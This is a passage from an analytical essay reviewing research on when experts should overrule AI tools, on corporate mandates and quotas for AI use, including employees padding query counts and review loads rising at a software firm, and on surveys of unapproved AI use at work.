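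Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the program's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own judgment even though both were based on the same image. If a faint shadow misleads both the radiologist and the program, their agreement feels like confirmation even though it is weak evidence. The researchers concluded that most cases should go either to the program alone or to a radiologist who does not see its estimate. That advice might not hold for radiologists who had used one program for years and learned where it goes wrong, which the experiment gave its participants little chance to do.

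Many other experiments show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the experiments mostly test how well people do when they can overrule the AI. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. A firm that checks only whether AI helps its staff will therefore get an encouraging result, even if the AI would have done better alone.

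The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, but when the AI was better, giving a person the final say made the results worse than the AI's own. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time in two different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI's help, so their overrides lowered accuracy by four points compared with the AI alone. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. In terms of the condition above, *e* was the same in both tasks, and only people's skill at choosing when to disagree differed.

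*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the average loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues counted only the studies from 2022 and 2023. That might have meant people were getting better at working with AI, but the loss has reappeared in newer work. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to gather 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone, but 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so the exact figure could well change, but its direction matches the earlier review.

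Field research helps explain why experts get so little from a tool that is often right. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital who used AI to look for breast cancer, look for lung cancer or estimate the age of children's bones. The programs often disagreed with the radiologist's first opinion and gave no reasons, which left the radiologists less certain. Radiologists in only one department consistently questioned the AI's result, compared it with what they knew and worked it into their final judgment. Those in the other two mostly kept their own opinion.

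Those radiologists technically overruled the program, but not because they had considered its answer and judged it wrong. This kind of field study cannot show which department made fewer mistakes, but it does suggest that many overrides in everyday work happen because experts lack the time or any way to check the tool's answer. If so, a hospital that counts every override as expert disagreement will misread many of them.

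### Doctors who receive wrong advice

An expert who never disagrees with a tool adds no safety. Researchers test doctors for automation bias by giving them incorrect advice and counting how many accept it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with a suggested rating for each, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Overrides should help most when a tool is wrong this often, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

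That experiment used a rating scale, but language models write fluent explanations, which could make a wrong answer more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial that tested this. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI each received six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. About 70 per cent did. The researchers had put serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group, which scored significantly lower.

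AI-Rx, a health care newsletter, reports that physicians given correct chatbot suggestions scored 84.9 per cent. Those whose suggestions included errors scored 14 points lower, and their first-choice diagnoses were right 18.3 points less often. The newsletter calls this the effect of exposure to AI, but both groups had the chatbot, so the gap measures the effect of its errors. The trial was small, but the results make it hard to believe that a short course will turn doctors into reliable checkers of AI, since these physicians had taken one and were free to ignore the chatbot.

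In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors diagnosed rare blood disorders, first alone and then with a model's answer. When the model's answer was misleading, the doctors' own answers stayed the same or got worse. Showing them the model's reasoning did not help, although they rated the misleading answers poorly. The estimates are extremely imprecise. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) similarly notes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust a wrong answer more. It adds that people defer more as an answer gets harder to check. Those are the cases where an employer most wants an expert.

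Some of the evidence is encouraging. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), 42 intermediate and senior orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases, first without a model's help and then with it. They corrected 25.9 per cent of their 1,680 diagnoses and never changed a right answer to a wrong one. Forming an opinion before seeing the model's answer, as these doctors did, may protect people against bad advice, but the study cannot confirm this because it had no group that saw the advice first.

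Doctors also ignore good advice from language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to a model alongside their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors with the model scored a median of 76 per cent and those without it 74, a difference that could be chance. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Taken alone, this trial suggests that doctors should defer more, whereas the one with planted errors suggests the opposite. In both trials, doctors could not tell when the model was wrong, so telling them to trust it more or less would only replace one kind of mistake with the other.

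The models in these trials are now old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. Nearly all the trials used written cases, in which participants could not ask the patient another question. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested a model that made suggestions during a simulated consultation, and still found signs that doctors relied on it too much.

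### Why doctors dismiss alerts

Doctors overruled computers long before they had chatbots, mostly by dismissing alerts. Some alerts prompt doctors for a reason, and their answers help explain a high override rate.

Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert about patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure at 15 primary care clinics. When a doctor opened the patient's record, the alert recommended a drug and provided a pre-filled order. The doctor had to accept the alert, postpone it or give a reason for overriding it. Doctors overrode 59.6 per cent of the 1,243 alerts and postponed 14.6 per cent.

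In nearly nine out of ten overrides, doctors said they would measure the blood pressure again, review the record or talk to the patient. Most of those are sensible things to do before prescribing a drug, although some doctors probably picked whichever reason closed the box fastest. Others typed comments, saying for example that the patient had reacted badly to the drug before, had normal readings at home or was seeing a specialist for the problem. One complained about an alert that stopped a visit from starting.

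The clinics' randomised trial showed that the alert worked, despite how often doctors overrode it. Doctors who saw the alert ordered treatment in line with its advice for 49.9 per cent of patients, against 34.6 per cent for doctors who did not see it, and their patients' blood pressure fell more. Doctors placed many of these orders outside the alert, so some had probably dismissed it and then followed its advice after speaking to the patient. A hospital that counts every dismissal as a rejection will therefore underestimate how useful its alerts are and how well its doctors respond to them.

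Accepting the alert caused problems too. In four cases a doctor seems to have ordered a drug through it by mistake. One patient noticed an unfamiliar blood pressure drug on a visit summary and wrote in to ask about it. If a stricter rule had made overriding harder, more of these doctors might have clicked "accept" to get on with the visit.

None of this proves that overrides are usually right. Samal and colleagues did not check whether patients whose alerts were dismissed fared better or worse than they would have on the drug. Angelova and colleagues cite research on doctors treating an irregular heartbeat, which found no measurable justification for most departures from the guidelines. They also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other people did, perhaps because they knew more. An override can come from ignorance or expertise,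 and the hospital has to look at the reasons and results to find out which.

### Letting only proven experts overrule

If one judge in ten makes better decisions than the program, a court could let that judge overrule it and require the others to follow its recommendations. Hospitals could do the same with doctors. In theory this keeps the good overrides and drops the rest, but it depends on the court or hospital being able to identify who those people are.

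An expert's credentials do not show how well they will judge when to overrule an AI tool. Experience did not separate good bail judges from bad ones, and very experienced radiologists still accepted many wrong AI ratings of mammograms. Agarwal and colleagues mention a later analysis of their data, which found that neither radiologists' characteristics nor their accuracy without AI could predict who would benefit from it.

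How often experts overrule a tool does not reliably show whose overrides are good. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms could limit discretion for managers who make many exceptions, and cite theoretical work showing that a cap on exceptions is sometimes best. A cap would have made sense in their firms, where the managers who overruled the hiring test most often had the worst results. In the bail court, good and bad judges overruled the tool about equally often, so a cap would have stopped good overrides along with bad ones.

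That leaves each person's record, which takes a long time to build up. Angelova and colleagues found their estimates too imprecise to rank individual bail judges reliably, even though the judges had decided about 600 cases each on average. In the worked example, the expert fixes 24 errors and adds 19 in every 1,000 cases, and that net gain of five could easily be luck. It would take roughly 7,000 cases before the gain was clearly more than chance (about two standard errors above zero). Few doctors see that many cases of one kind in a year, and by the time a doctor had seen enough, the supplier would probably have changed the tool.

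A hospital also has to know what the right answer was. It can often find out whether a scan showed a tumour, because some patients come back, but it rarely learns what would have happened with a different treatment. The researchers in the bail study could work this out only because the court had assigned judges almost at random, and few employers assign work that way.

Judging each kind of override is more practical than judging each doctor. The hospital could pool every case in which doctors overrode the tool's recommended dose because the patient had stopped taking another drug, and check how those patients fared. If they did well, any doctor could override for that reason. If overrides for another common reason led to bad results, the hospital could require a second opinion before anyone acted on it. This gives an answer sooner than waiting for each doctor's record. It also avoids telling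 most of the staff that their judgment does not count, which Hoffman and colleagues warn could demoralise them. People who never get to decide may also lose the skill over time.

Another option, proposed by Agarwal and colleagues, is to let the program handle the cases where it is confident and have a radiologist read the others without seeing its estimate. Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2026 review that people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task, though the studies that divided tasks this way may also have differed from the rest in other ways. The drawback is that no human checks the program's confident answers, which could be wrong.

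### The mistake that an average hides

Most of these studies compare averages, which count a missed cancer and a needless repeat scan as one error each. In the earlier example of a tool that is wrong 3 per cent of the time, the expert fixed about 14 errors and added about 19, so letting the expert overrule the tool reduced accuracy. But if one of the 14 was a dose that would have killed the patient and the 19 were repeat scans, almost any patient would rather have the expert there.

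Trials also often miss such errors. If a tool makes a certain dangerous mistake once in 5,000 cases, a trial of 1,000 cases has about an 80% chance of not including it. The researchers could then correctly report that the tool was more accurate than the doctors, without having seen the kind of case in which a doctor was needed. Blocks can also have rare bad effects, such as the delayed treatments in Philadelphia.

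People can use this argument to excuse any override, however poor, because nobody can rule out that the next one will prevent a disaster. Two findings count against relying on it without evidence. The bail judges did worse than the program even when the researchers weighted offences by their cost or counted only new arrests for violence. And in the experiments with planted errors, doctors accepted many answers that should have worried them. Errors that come up once in 5,000 cases are probably even harder to notice, since the doctor has seen the tool get everything else right. So a hospital that wants to keep overrides as protection against rare disasters should test whether its doctors catch dangerous errors. It can do this safely by planting such errors in the advice on past cases, as these experiments did.

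A rare catch can also protect more than one patient. If a radiologist misreads an unusual scan, the mistake affects that scan, but a program that misreads it will probably misread similar scans in every hospital that uses it. Under the condition, an override counts as one corrected case, even if the report that follows leads the supplier to fix the fault for everyone. Such a fix requires the doctor to write down what was wrong and someone to read it. At the clinics that Samal and colleagues studied, doctors overrode 742 alerts and typed 98 comments, few enough for one person to read in an afternoon.

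## What happens when using AI is compulsory?

A doctor who may overrule an AI tool can usually also choose not to use it. Under a usage mandate, staff may still reject the AI's answer, but they have to ask for one even if they don't expect it to help.

Technology companies set the best-known mandates. In a spring 2025 memo quoted by Willison (2025), the chief executive of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, told staff that using AI well was now "a fundamental expectation" and that performance reviews would include questions about it. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, gave his engineers until the end of the week to start using the company's AI coding tools. He called those who missed the deadline to a Saturday meeting and fired those who had no good reason for missing it, Fortune (2025) reported. Accenture, a consulting company, told associate directors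 and senior managers that they would have to use its AI tools consistently to be considered for top promotions, and began to track some employees' weekly log-ins, according to Fortune (2026).

Meta told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026. One employee then built a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 colleagues by the number of tokens they used. Fortune (2026) reported that they used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per person. Nobody reads or types that much, so unattended agents presumably used most of the tokens.

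Some of these companies pulled back during 2026, mainly because of cost. A Bain & Company consultant told ABC News that clients' token bills had been doubling almost every other month (*A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades*, 2026). At $200 per developer, a company with 20,000 developers pays $4 million a month. The Information (2026) reported that in June Meta said it would limit employees' tokens, weeks after pushing them to adopt AI tools. In September Meta told engineers that it would not judge their work by token counts or adoption dashboards. It called this a clarification and said it had never used labels such as "AI Native" in reviews, but some employees disagreed, according to Cornelißen's *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (2026).

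Accenture's costs came partly from trivial work. *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* (Cox, 2026) described leaked audio about staff using large numbers of tokens to turn PDF files into presentation slides. *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) recounts that by October Accenture was funding Anthropic's Claude centrally at $29 per person per month and charging anything more to project budgets, although Accenture denied that this was a firm limit. By contrast, Fortune (2026) reported in May that Coinbase's Armstrong was still praising AI for speeding up the company's engineers.

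A company that drops a target for AI use because of the cost may not have learned whether the target improved or worsened anyone's work. To find out, researchers need to see what staff did to meet it.

### A quota of 200 queries a month

Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, had access to the full text of every query that about 5,000 employees sent to an AI assistant at a large medical-device company in China. The company opened the assistant to its sales, research, technical support and administrative staff on 1 March 2025. It ran on DeepSeek models that the company had adapted to its own technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could use it to put together a customer profile and a pitch in about ten minutes instead of 40 to 60.

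Only 14.8 per cent of staff tried the AI tool in the first month. The chief executive's office therefore required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month from 31 March. Staff got a formal warning the first time they missed the target, and those who kept missing it faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay.

By the end of June, 59.1 per cent of employees had used the assistant at least once. Some would have used it without the mandate, and this first stage has no comparison group because every branch had the same rule. But use jumped so suddenly in April that the mandate very probably caused most of the increase. Three months into the mandate, about two in five employees had still not sent a query. Either managers enforced the rule loosely or many people preferred to risk the fine.

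Those who did use the assistant mostly stopped once they had met the target. In a typical month when the target was 200 queries, 12 per cent of active users submitted exactly 200 and 95 per cent submitted no more than 220. Their totals would have varied much more if they had been asking questions when they needed answers. They also put off their queries, submitting about 3 per cent of the month's total on each working day early in the month and 7 or 8 per cent on each of the last days.

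To measure gaming, Gong and colleagues counted a query as repeated if it exactly matched one the same person had sent earlier that month. They used a language model to judge whether each query related to the person's job, and its judgments agreed closely with those of people who classified a sample of 1,000 queries. By these measures, 31 per cent of the queries were repeated or off-task. The true share of padding could well be higher, because employees can also fill a quota with new, sensible work questions whose answers they don't need. Some of the repeats were probably honest attempts to get a better answer, although such attempts would not pile up just before the deadline.

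#### Comparing branches that switched at different times

Three months into the scheme, branches told headquarters that staff found 200 queries time-consuming, and headquarters cut the target to 100 without looking at the logs. It announced the cut in a memo instead of a formal notice, and the branches interpreted the memo differently. Nineteen switched to the new target in July, others waited for confirmation and switched later, and 15 were still enforcing the old target at the end of December.

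This muddle was very useful to the researchers. If every branch had switched in July, a drop in queries in August could have come from the lower target, from summer holidays or from people losing interest. Because some branches kept the old target, Gong and colleagues could compare changes over the same months. Suppose, to take invented figures, that average use fell from 110 to 75 queries in branches that had switched and from 110 to 105 in branches that had not. The season or some other shared cause would explain the fall of five that both groups had in common, and the lower target would explain the other 30. The researchers did this for all branches and months together with a model of this form:

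*queries = employee's usual level + that month's general level + β × lower target + chance*

"Lower target" is 1 if the employee's branch had switched by that month and 0 otherwise, so *β* is the effect of switching.

The method assumes that the branches would have changed in parallel without the switch, which seems reasonable. Before they switched, the branches had similar staff and similar trends in AI use, and when the researchers randomly reassigned the switching dates 1,000 times, the estimated effects centred on zero. A branch that acts on a memo at once may be better run than one that ignores it, but the model accounts for lasting differences of that sort by comparing each employee with their own past. The comparison would mislead only if something else changed in those branches at about the time they switched.

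Lowering the target cut use by about 29 queries per employee per month, or 30 per cent, and 26 of those 29 were repeated or off-task. The number of useful queries fell by fewer than three, which could be chance, and queries that closely matched the person's job became more common. Even employees who had tried the assistant before it was compulsory sent fewer repeated or off-task queries under the lower target, so the higher target had probably led them to pad their totals too. Some gaming continued under the lower target of 100, with 18 per cent of queries still repeated or off-task and 11 per cent of active users stopping at exactly 100. But a quarter of active users now went past 110, so more people were using the assistant for reasons of their own.

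Sales per salesperson rose by 7 per cent. This finding is the most likely to appeal to managers, but it is also the least certain, because it comes from just over 500 salespeople in only eight branches and the plausible range is roughly 1 to 13 per cent. Time saved can hardly explain the increase. Even if each of the 26 dropped queries had taken five minutes, which is generous for a copied and pasted question, a salesperson would have gained about two hours, or a little over 1 per cent of a working month. The end-of-month rush might matter more, if staff had been filling quotas on days when they would otherwise have been closing sales. Gong and colleagues mention this possibility but could not separate its effect from those of the other explanations.

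The study concludes that a company should expect to revise a target as it learns how staff respond. That is good advice, but this company didn't quite follow it, because it acted on complaints and never looked at its own data. A chart of the first month's totals would probably have shown the spike at 200 straight away. The study also can't show whether a target of 100 is better than none, because no branch dropped the requirement. Keeping the higher target and punishing people for padding would mostly teach them to pad with better questions.

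### A software company told to double its output

Employees can inflate a count of their AI queries without involving anyone else. A count of finished work is harder to fake if colleagues have to accept each piece, but those colleagues then have to deal with the extra work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers to say that they should use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product. Because the target was for output, an engineer could have met it without AI, but the company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools and made clear that it expected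 engineers to use them.

He and colleagues had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in the first four months of 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target, but only in the tenth month.

Very little changed when the email went out. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with the output of colleagues whose AI use had not changed, much as Gong and colleagues compared branches. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12 per cent, and the gain grew with use, bringing output to about 1.5 times its original level by April 2026. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, when output rose for everyone at once, and nobody can say how much of that rise came from better models, AI programs that reviewed code,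 or something unrelated to AI.

The mandate may have helped by prompting developers to start, since most took up the newer of the two coding tools in the months after it. But a mandate alone probably won't produce the results an employer wants, because gains depended on how much each developer used the tools. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Part of that difference must arise because productive developers have more work to give the tools. Spending on one of the tools also rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

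The easiest way to cheat would have been to split one change into several, but developers seem not to have done this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and very small ones became less common. The number of new features per developer roughly doubled, and extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. The increase in size is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because AI tools may write longer code than a person would for the same job. The researchers say their checks are evidence against gaming but don't show that the extra code was worth having.

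#### Twice as much to review

Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company kept up mostly by using AI to review the code. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, and the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. On these figures, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

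Code review also changed. The share of pull requests approved silently, meaning without any written comment from the reviewer, hardly moved from about half. The share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month but silently approved twice as many changes as before. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention to give, even as the volume of changes grew.

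An experienced engineer can read a ten-line change, see that it is right and approve it without comment. But the record would look the same if the engineer had not read the change, and a clinician's approval of an AI-drafted note has the same problem. This matters for any employer that wants a sign-off rule for AI-assisted work. The rule reported at Amazon would have relied on senior engineers, and this company ran short of reviewers.

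#### Why steady reverts matter

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one, known as reverts, declined slightly over the period. It should have risen if reviewers were letting many more bad changes through. In the weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. This is evidence against the simple view that a company will soon have worse software if it makes its experts use AI and then overloads its reviewers. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught the mistakes that people used to catch. Many of the lost human comments may also have been about style and never prevented much harm.

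He and colleagues rightly treat the result only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. A revert happens only if somebody notices the fault and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. Reverts therefore do not reflect security holes that nobody has found yet, or code that works today but that no one will understand in two years. Engineers also often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests in general (2.6 against 1.8 times). The company had no data on whether these fixes dealt with old faults or new ones.

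The number of reverts can also rise while their share of pull requests holds steady. Reverts per developer grew to 1.4 times their earlier level, though pull requests grew faster. The company would say that each change had become no riskier, but customers, who are affected by every failure, might notice that there were more of them.

The researchers recommend that companies with such targets also set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes may go through without a human reader. The second suggestion seems better, because reviewers under pressure could also game a target for thoroughness, easily enough, by typing pointless comments.

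### How managers introduce the tool

Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford University, Roshni Raveendhran of the University of Virginia and Tami Kim of Dartmouth College interviewed 184 employees at a law firm, an advertising agency and an IT services company. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), employees who were required to use AI felt that their work had lost its meaning, which put them off learning anything new. One said that whatever they learned today would probably be out of date within a month.

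The researchers then spent nearly two years at the law firm watching two divisions that did the same kind of legal work and had the same size, pay and promotion structure. Both had the same licence for LawBot, the researchers' name for a program that helps draft contracts and nondisclosure agreements. In one division, the manager told the paralegals that the program would let them draft faster. They used it for their existing tasks and reported feeling like cogs in a machine. In the other, the manager asked the paralegals which tasks bored them and what they had always wanted to do but never had time for. They tried the program on legal research and case analysis, swapped tips and asked to sit in on strategy meetings with the lawyers. They used it 58 per cent more than the first group and experimented with it 70 per cent more.

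The evidence is thinner than Stanford HAI suggested when it advised employers, in a headline, to stop selling AI as a productivity tool. The second manager also provided formal training, weekly lunches to share lessons, sessions with the supplier, mentoring, and weekly time to experiment. Any of these could have raised use by itself, and Karunakaran says that the promise would have been "little more than cheap talk" without them. With only one manager on each side, their personalities could also explain part of the difference. An employer could reasonably conclude that the whole package led to more use of the program than a push for speed did, but it is unclear which part of the package mattered.

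Using AI more also does not mean using it more safely. A standard nondisclosure agreement is fairly easy to check, but legal research is much harder because the checker has to know what the program left out. The paralegals who experimented more were probably taking on riskier tasks, with better training and more contact with the lawyers who could correct them. The riskier tasks could have led to more mistakes, and the training and contact with lawyers to fewer, but the published figures cover only how much the paralegals used the program.

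*Unravelling the Deep Tensions of Human-AI Collaboration*, an article in the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, reports similar findings from a study of Danish hospital staff who use AI to help interpret medical images. Clinicians paused, checked results twice, or made their own assessment before looking at the program's. The researchers thought these clinicians were learning where the program could be trusted, though managers can easily mistake this behaviour for resistance. In the hospitals that succeeded, managers did not mandate compliance and let clinicians test the program and disagree with it. One radiology department used AI as a second reader, and its doctors marked the cases where they disagreed with it and reviewed them together.

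That department was collecting the same kind of information a hospital gets from reading doctors' reasons for overriding alerts. This is a sensible way to start with any new tool, and a quota would interfere with it, because time spent discussing ten disagreements does not raise a monthly count. But the article gives no outcome figures and does not explain how the researchers judged success. Hospitals with relaxed, competent management may also be better at introducing anything new, including AI.

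### Losing the skill that catches errors

Experts notice a tool's mistakes partly because they can do the work themselves, so they may get worse at noticing them if they stop doing it. Compulsory use makes this more likely, because people with a choice can keep doing some of the work themselves, while a quota or a target of near-universal use gives them a reason not to. In the earlier worked example with 1,000 cases, after a modest loss of skill, the expert's overrides of the weaker tool did more harm than good.

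Feng, Yun and Wang (2026), in *From Junior to Senior*, interviewed ten junior and ten senior software engineers in the United States and asked the juniors to use an AI agent to find a fault. Both groups feared that their skills were fading and that they understood less of their own code. On unfamiliar tasks, juniors often relied too heavily on the agent or tried to correct its errors without much idea of what was wrong, while seniors used it more selectively. Company policies and default settings limited what the engineers could do with AI before they could act on their own preferences, so an engineer who wants to practise without AI may not be free to.

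*The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026) reports on interviews with 21 staff at a large Danish software company. A year earlier, the company had started promoting AI with internal campaigns, "AI ambassadors" and a scale of "AI maturity" on which staff assessed themselves. Some engineers had nevertheless developed routines to keep their skills up. Many were anxious about being answerable for code that they had not written and had to work to understand. Few of them opposed AI, so a manager would have been wrong to put these worries down to resistance. The researchers suggest that companies stop measuring individuals' adoption and recognise checking as real work.

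This evidence comes from interviews, and people can overestimate or underestimate their own skills. The best-known attempt to measure a loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel that may turn into cancer. A study of several Polish centres, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI before and after their centres began using a program that points out such growths. The doctors found growths in a smaller share of these patients after the program was introduced.

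The study compared two periods with different patients in each, and it included no centres that went without AI throughout. If the later patients were healthier, or the doctors busier, detection would have fallen without any loss of skill. The doctors also used AI routinely, which is different from having to meet an employer's quota. Even if doctors do worse alone, they may still find more growths with the program than they used to find without it. The lost skill matters when the program is switched off or misses something that only the doctor might see.

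If using AI does weaken doctors' own skills, hospitals could deal with this cheaply by having doctors do some examinations without it and comparing their results over the years. A mandate would have to allow such examinations. If every examination had to use the program, nobody would find out that a doctor's own skills had declined until the program failed.

### Use, output and safety

Almost none of what these researchers measured was safety. Gong and colleagues knew what staff had asked the assistant and how much the salespeople sold, but did not check whether the assistant's answers were right. This matters a good deal at a medical-device company, where a salesperson who passes on a wrong specification may win the order and leave a hospital using the equipment incorrectly. The law firm study concerned use and experiments. He and colleagues came closest to measuring safety, by counting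 reverts and follow-up fixes.

There is evidence that quotas for AI use produce a lot of pointless activity, and that a push for more output can use up the time of the people who check it. Both could plausibly lead to harm. For example, staff who send questions only to meet a quota have no reason to read the answers carefully, and may get into the habit of not reading them. But it is too early to say that compulsory use makes expert work more dangerous.

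Compulsory use could also make work safer. If doctors had been free to switch off the alert about kidney disease and blood pressure, patients would probably have benefited less. Similarly, a hospital might require a well-tested program to give every mammogram a second reading. This rule applies to a task where the program has been shown to help, and staff can't game it by inventing extra mammograms. A monthly quota of queries has neither advantage, because employees can meet it by asking anything.

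None of the researchers here assigned some staff to compulsory use and left others to choose. At the medical-device company every branch had a target, and at the software company the mandate reached everyone on the same day, so He and colleagues did not try to estimate its separate effect. The law firm's managers differed in too many ways for comparisons between them to isolate the effect of compulsion. A proper test would randomly assign branches or wards to a target, to no target, or to a requirement that covers only particular tasks. Reviewers who did not know which group had produced the work would check samples of it for errors, including some the researchers had planted. At the end, everyone would do a few cases without AI, to see whether anyone had lost skill.

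Researchers would also need to monitor AI use in the voluntary group. Staff who ignore the approved assistant may be using a different chatbot on their phones, which the company's logs would miss, and the trial would then compare one kind of AI use with another. Employers could run most of this cheaply, because they often introduce new rules one branch at a time and could randomise the order.

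## How common is unapproved AI use, and what harm has it done?

Company logs don't record chatbot use on employees' own phones, so researchers mostly rely on surveys to measure unapproved use. Between about a fifth and four-fifths of respondents say they use unapproved tools, depending on the survey. Much of that variation arises because the surveys asked different people about different things.

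### What the surveys asked

Nicole Gillespie and Steve Lockey of Melbourne Business School led the largest survey, with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. They questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, starting in November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. KPMG (2025) reported that 44 per cent of employees who used AI at work had used it in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 48 per cent had put company information, such as sales or customer data, into a public AI tool.

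The 44 per cent includes people who said they did this "rarely". Without them, the figure is 31 per cent. Both figures exclude employees who never use AI, who made up 27 per cent of the workforce in the survey. If they cover everyone else, about 32 per cent of all employees had broken a rule, and about 23 per cent had done so more than rarely.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 78 per cent of AI users brought their own AI tools to work. Only 75 per cent of the people surveyed used generative AI, so this is a little under 60 per cent of everyone surveyed. Their use was not necessarily unapproved, since an employer may have no rule against it or may not mind.

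Technology companies paid for the main surveys published in 2026. Lenovo, which sells computers and workplace services, found that between a fifth and a third of staff used AI without their IT department's oversight (HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*). BlackFog, which sells software to stop data leaving a company, found that 49 per cent used unapproved tools (IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*, 2026). Two other surveys came from TrustedTech, which sells Microsoft software licences (Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI*), and PagerDuty, which sells software for handling system failures (TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'*). Neither article gives a sample size, so these two surveys deserve less weight.

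| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne and KPMG | Employees who use AI, 47 countries | Using AI in ways that break the employer's policies | 44% |
| Microsoft and LinkedIn | Knowledge workers who use AI | Bringing their own AI tools to work | 78% |
| Lenovo | 6,000 staff of large organisations, 12 countries | Using AI outside the IT department's oversight | 20 to 33% |
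| BlackFog | 2,000 staff of larger UK and US companies | Using tools the employer has not approved | 49% |
| TrustedTech | UK and US workers | Using unapproved tools | 31% of ordinary staff, 65% of decision-makers |
| PagerDuty | Office workers | Ever using tools they thought were not permitted | 66% |

PagerDuty's figure for banned tools is higher than BlackFog's for unapproved ones, even though every banned tool is unapproved and many unapproved tools have never been mentioned in any rule. PagerDuty asked whether people had ever used such a tool and BlackFog asked whether they use one now, which probably explains part of the difference. The two companies also surveyed different people.

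Undisclosed use differs from unapproved use. In the KPMG study, 61 per cent of AI users had avoided revealing that they used it, but some of them were presumably hiding a tool they were allowed to use. Other people use a forbidden tool openly, and 21 per cent of BlackFog's respondents thought their employer would overlook this as long as the work was done on time.

The companies selling security software and licences benefit from high estimates of unapproved use, and KPMG advises clients on AI. A broad survey question can produce a high estimate without anyone inventing data. But people also under-report their own rule-breaking, even anonymously, as KPMG acknowledged. A fair estimate is that about a third of office staff use unapproved tools fairly regularly, and perhaps half have done so at least once.

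#### Do bans make it worse?

KPMG also found that 67 per cent of employees whose employer had banned generative AI had broken the rules or uploaded sensitive material, compared with 56 per cent where a policy guided its use and 33 per cent where there was no policy. KPMG took this as a sign that outright bans may not work.

The comparison can't show that bans cause rule-breaking. Only 6 per cent of employees reported a ban, and employers are more likely to impose one after finding that staff have put company data into a chatbot. Part of the gap also comes from the question itself, because employees can't break a policy that doesn't exist. The figures do show that much AI use continues despite a ban.

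### What network and device records show

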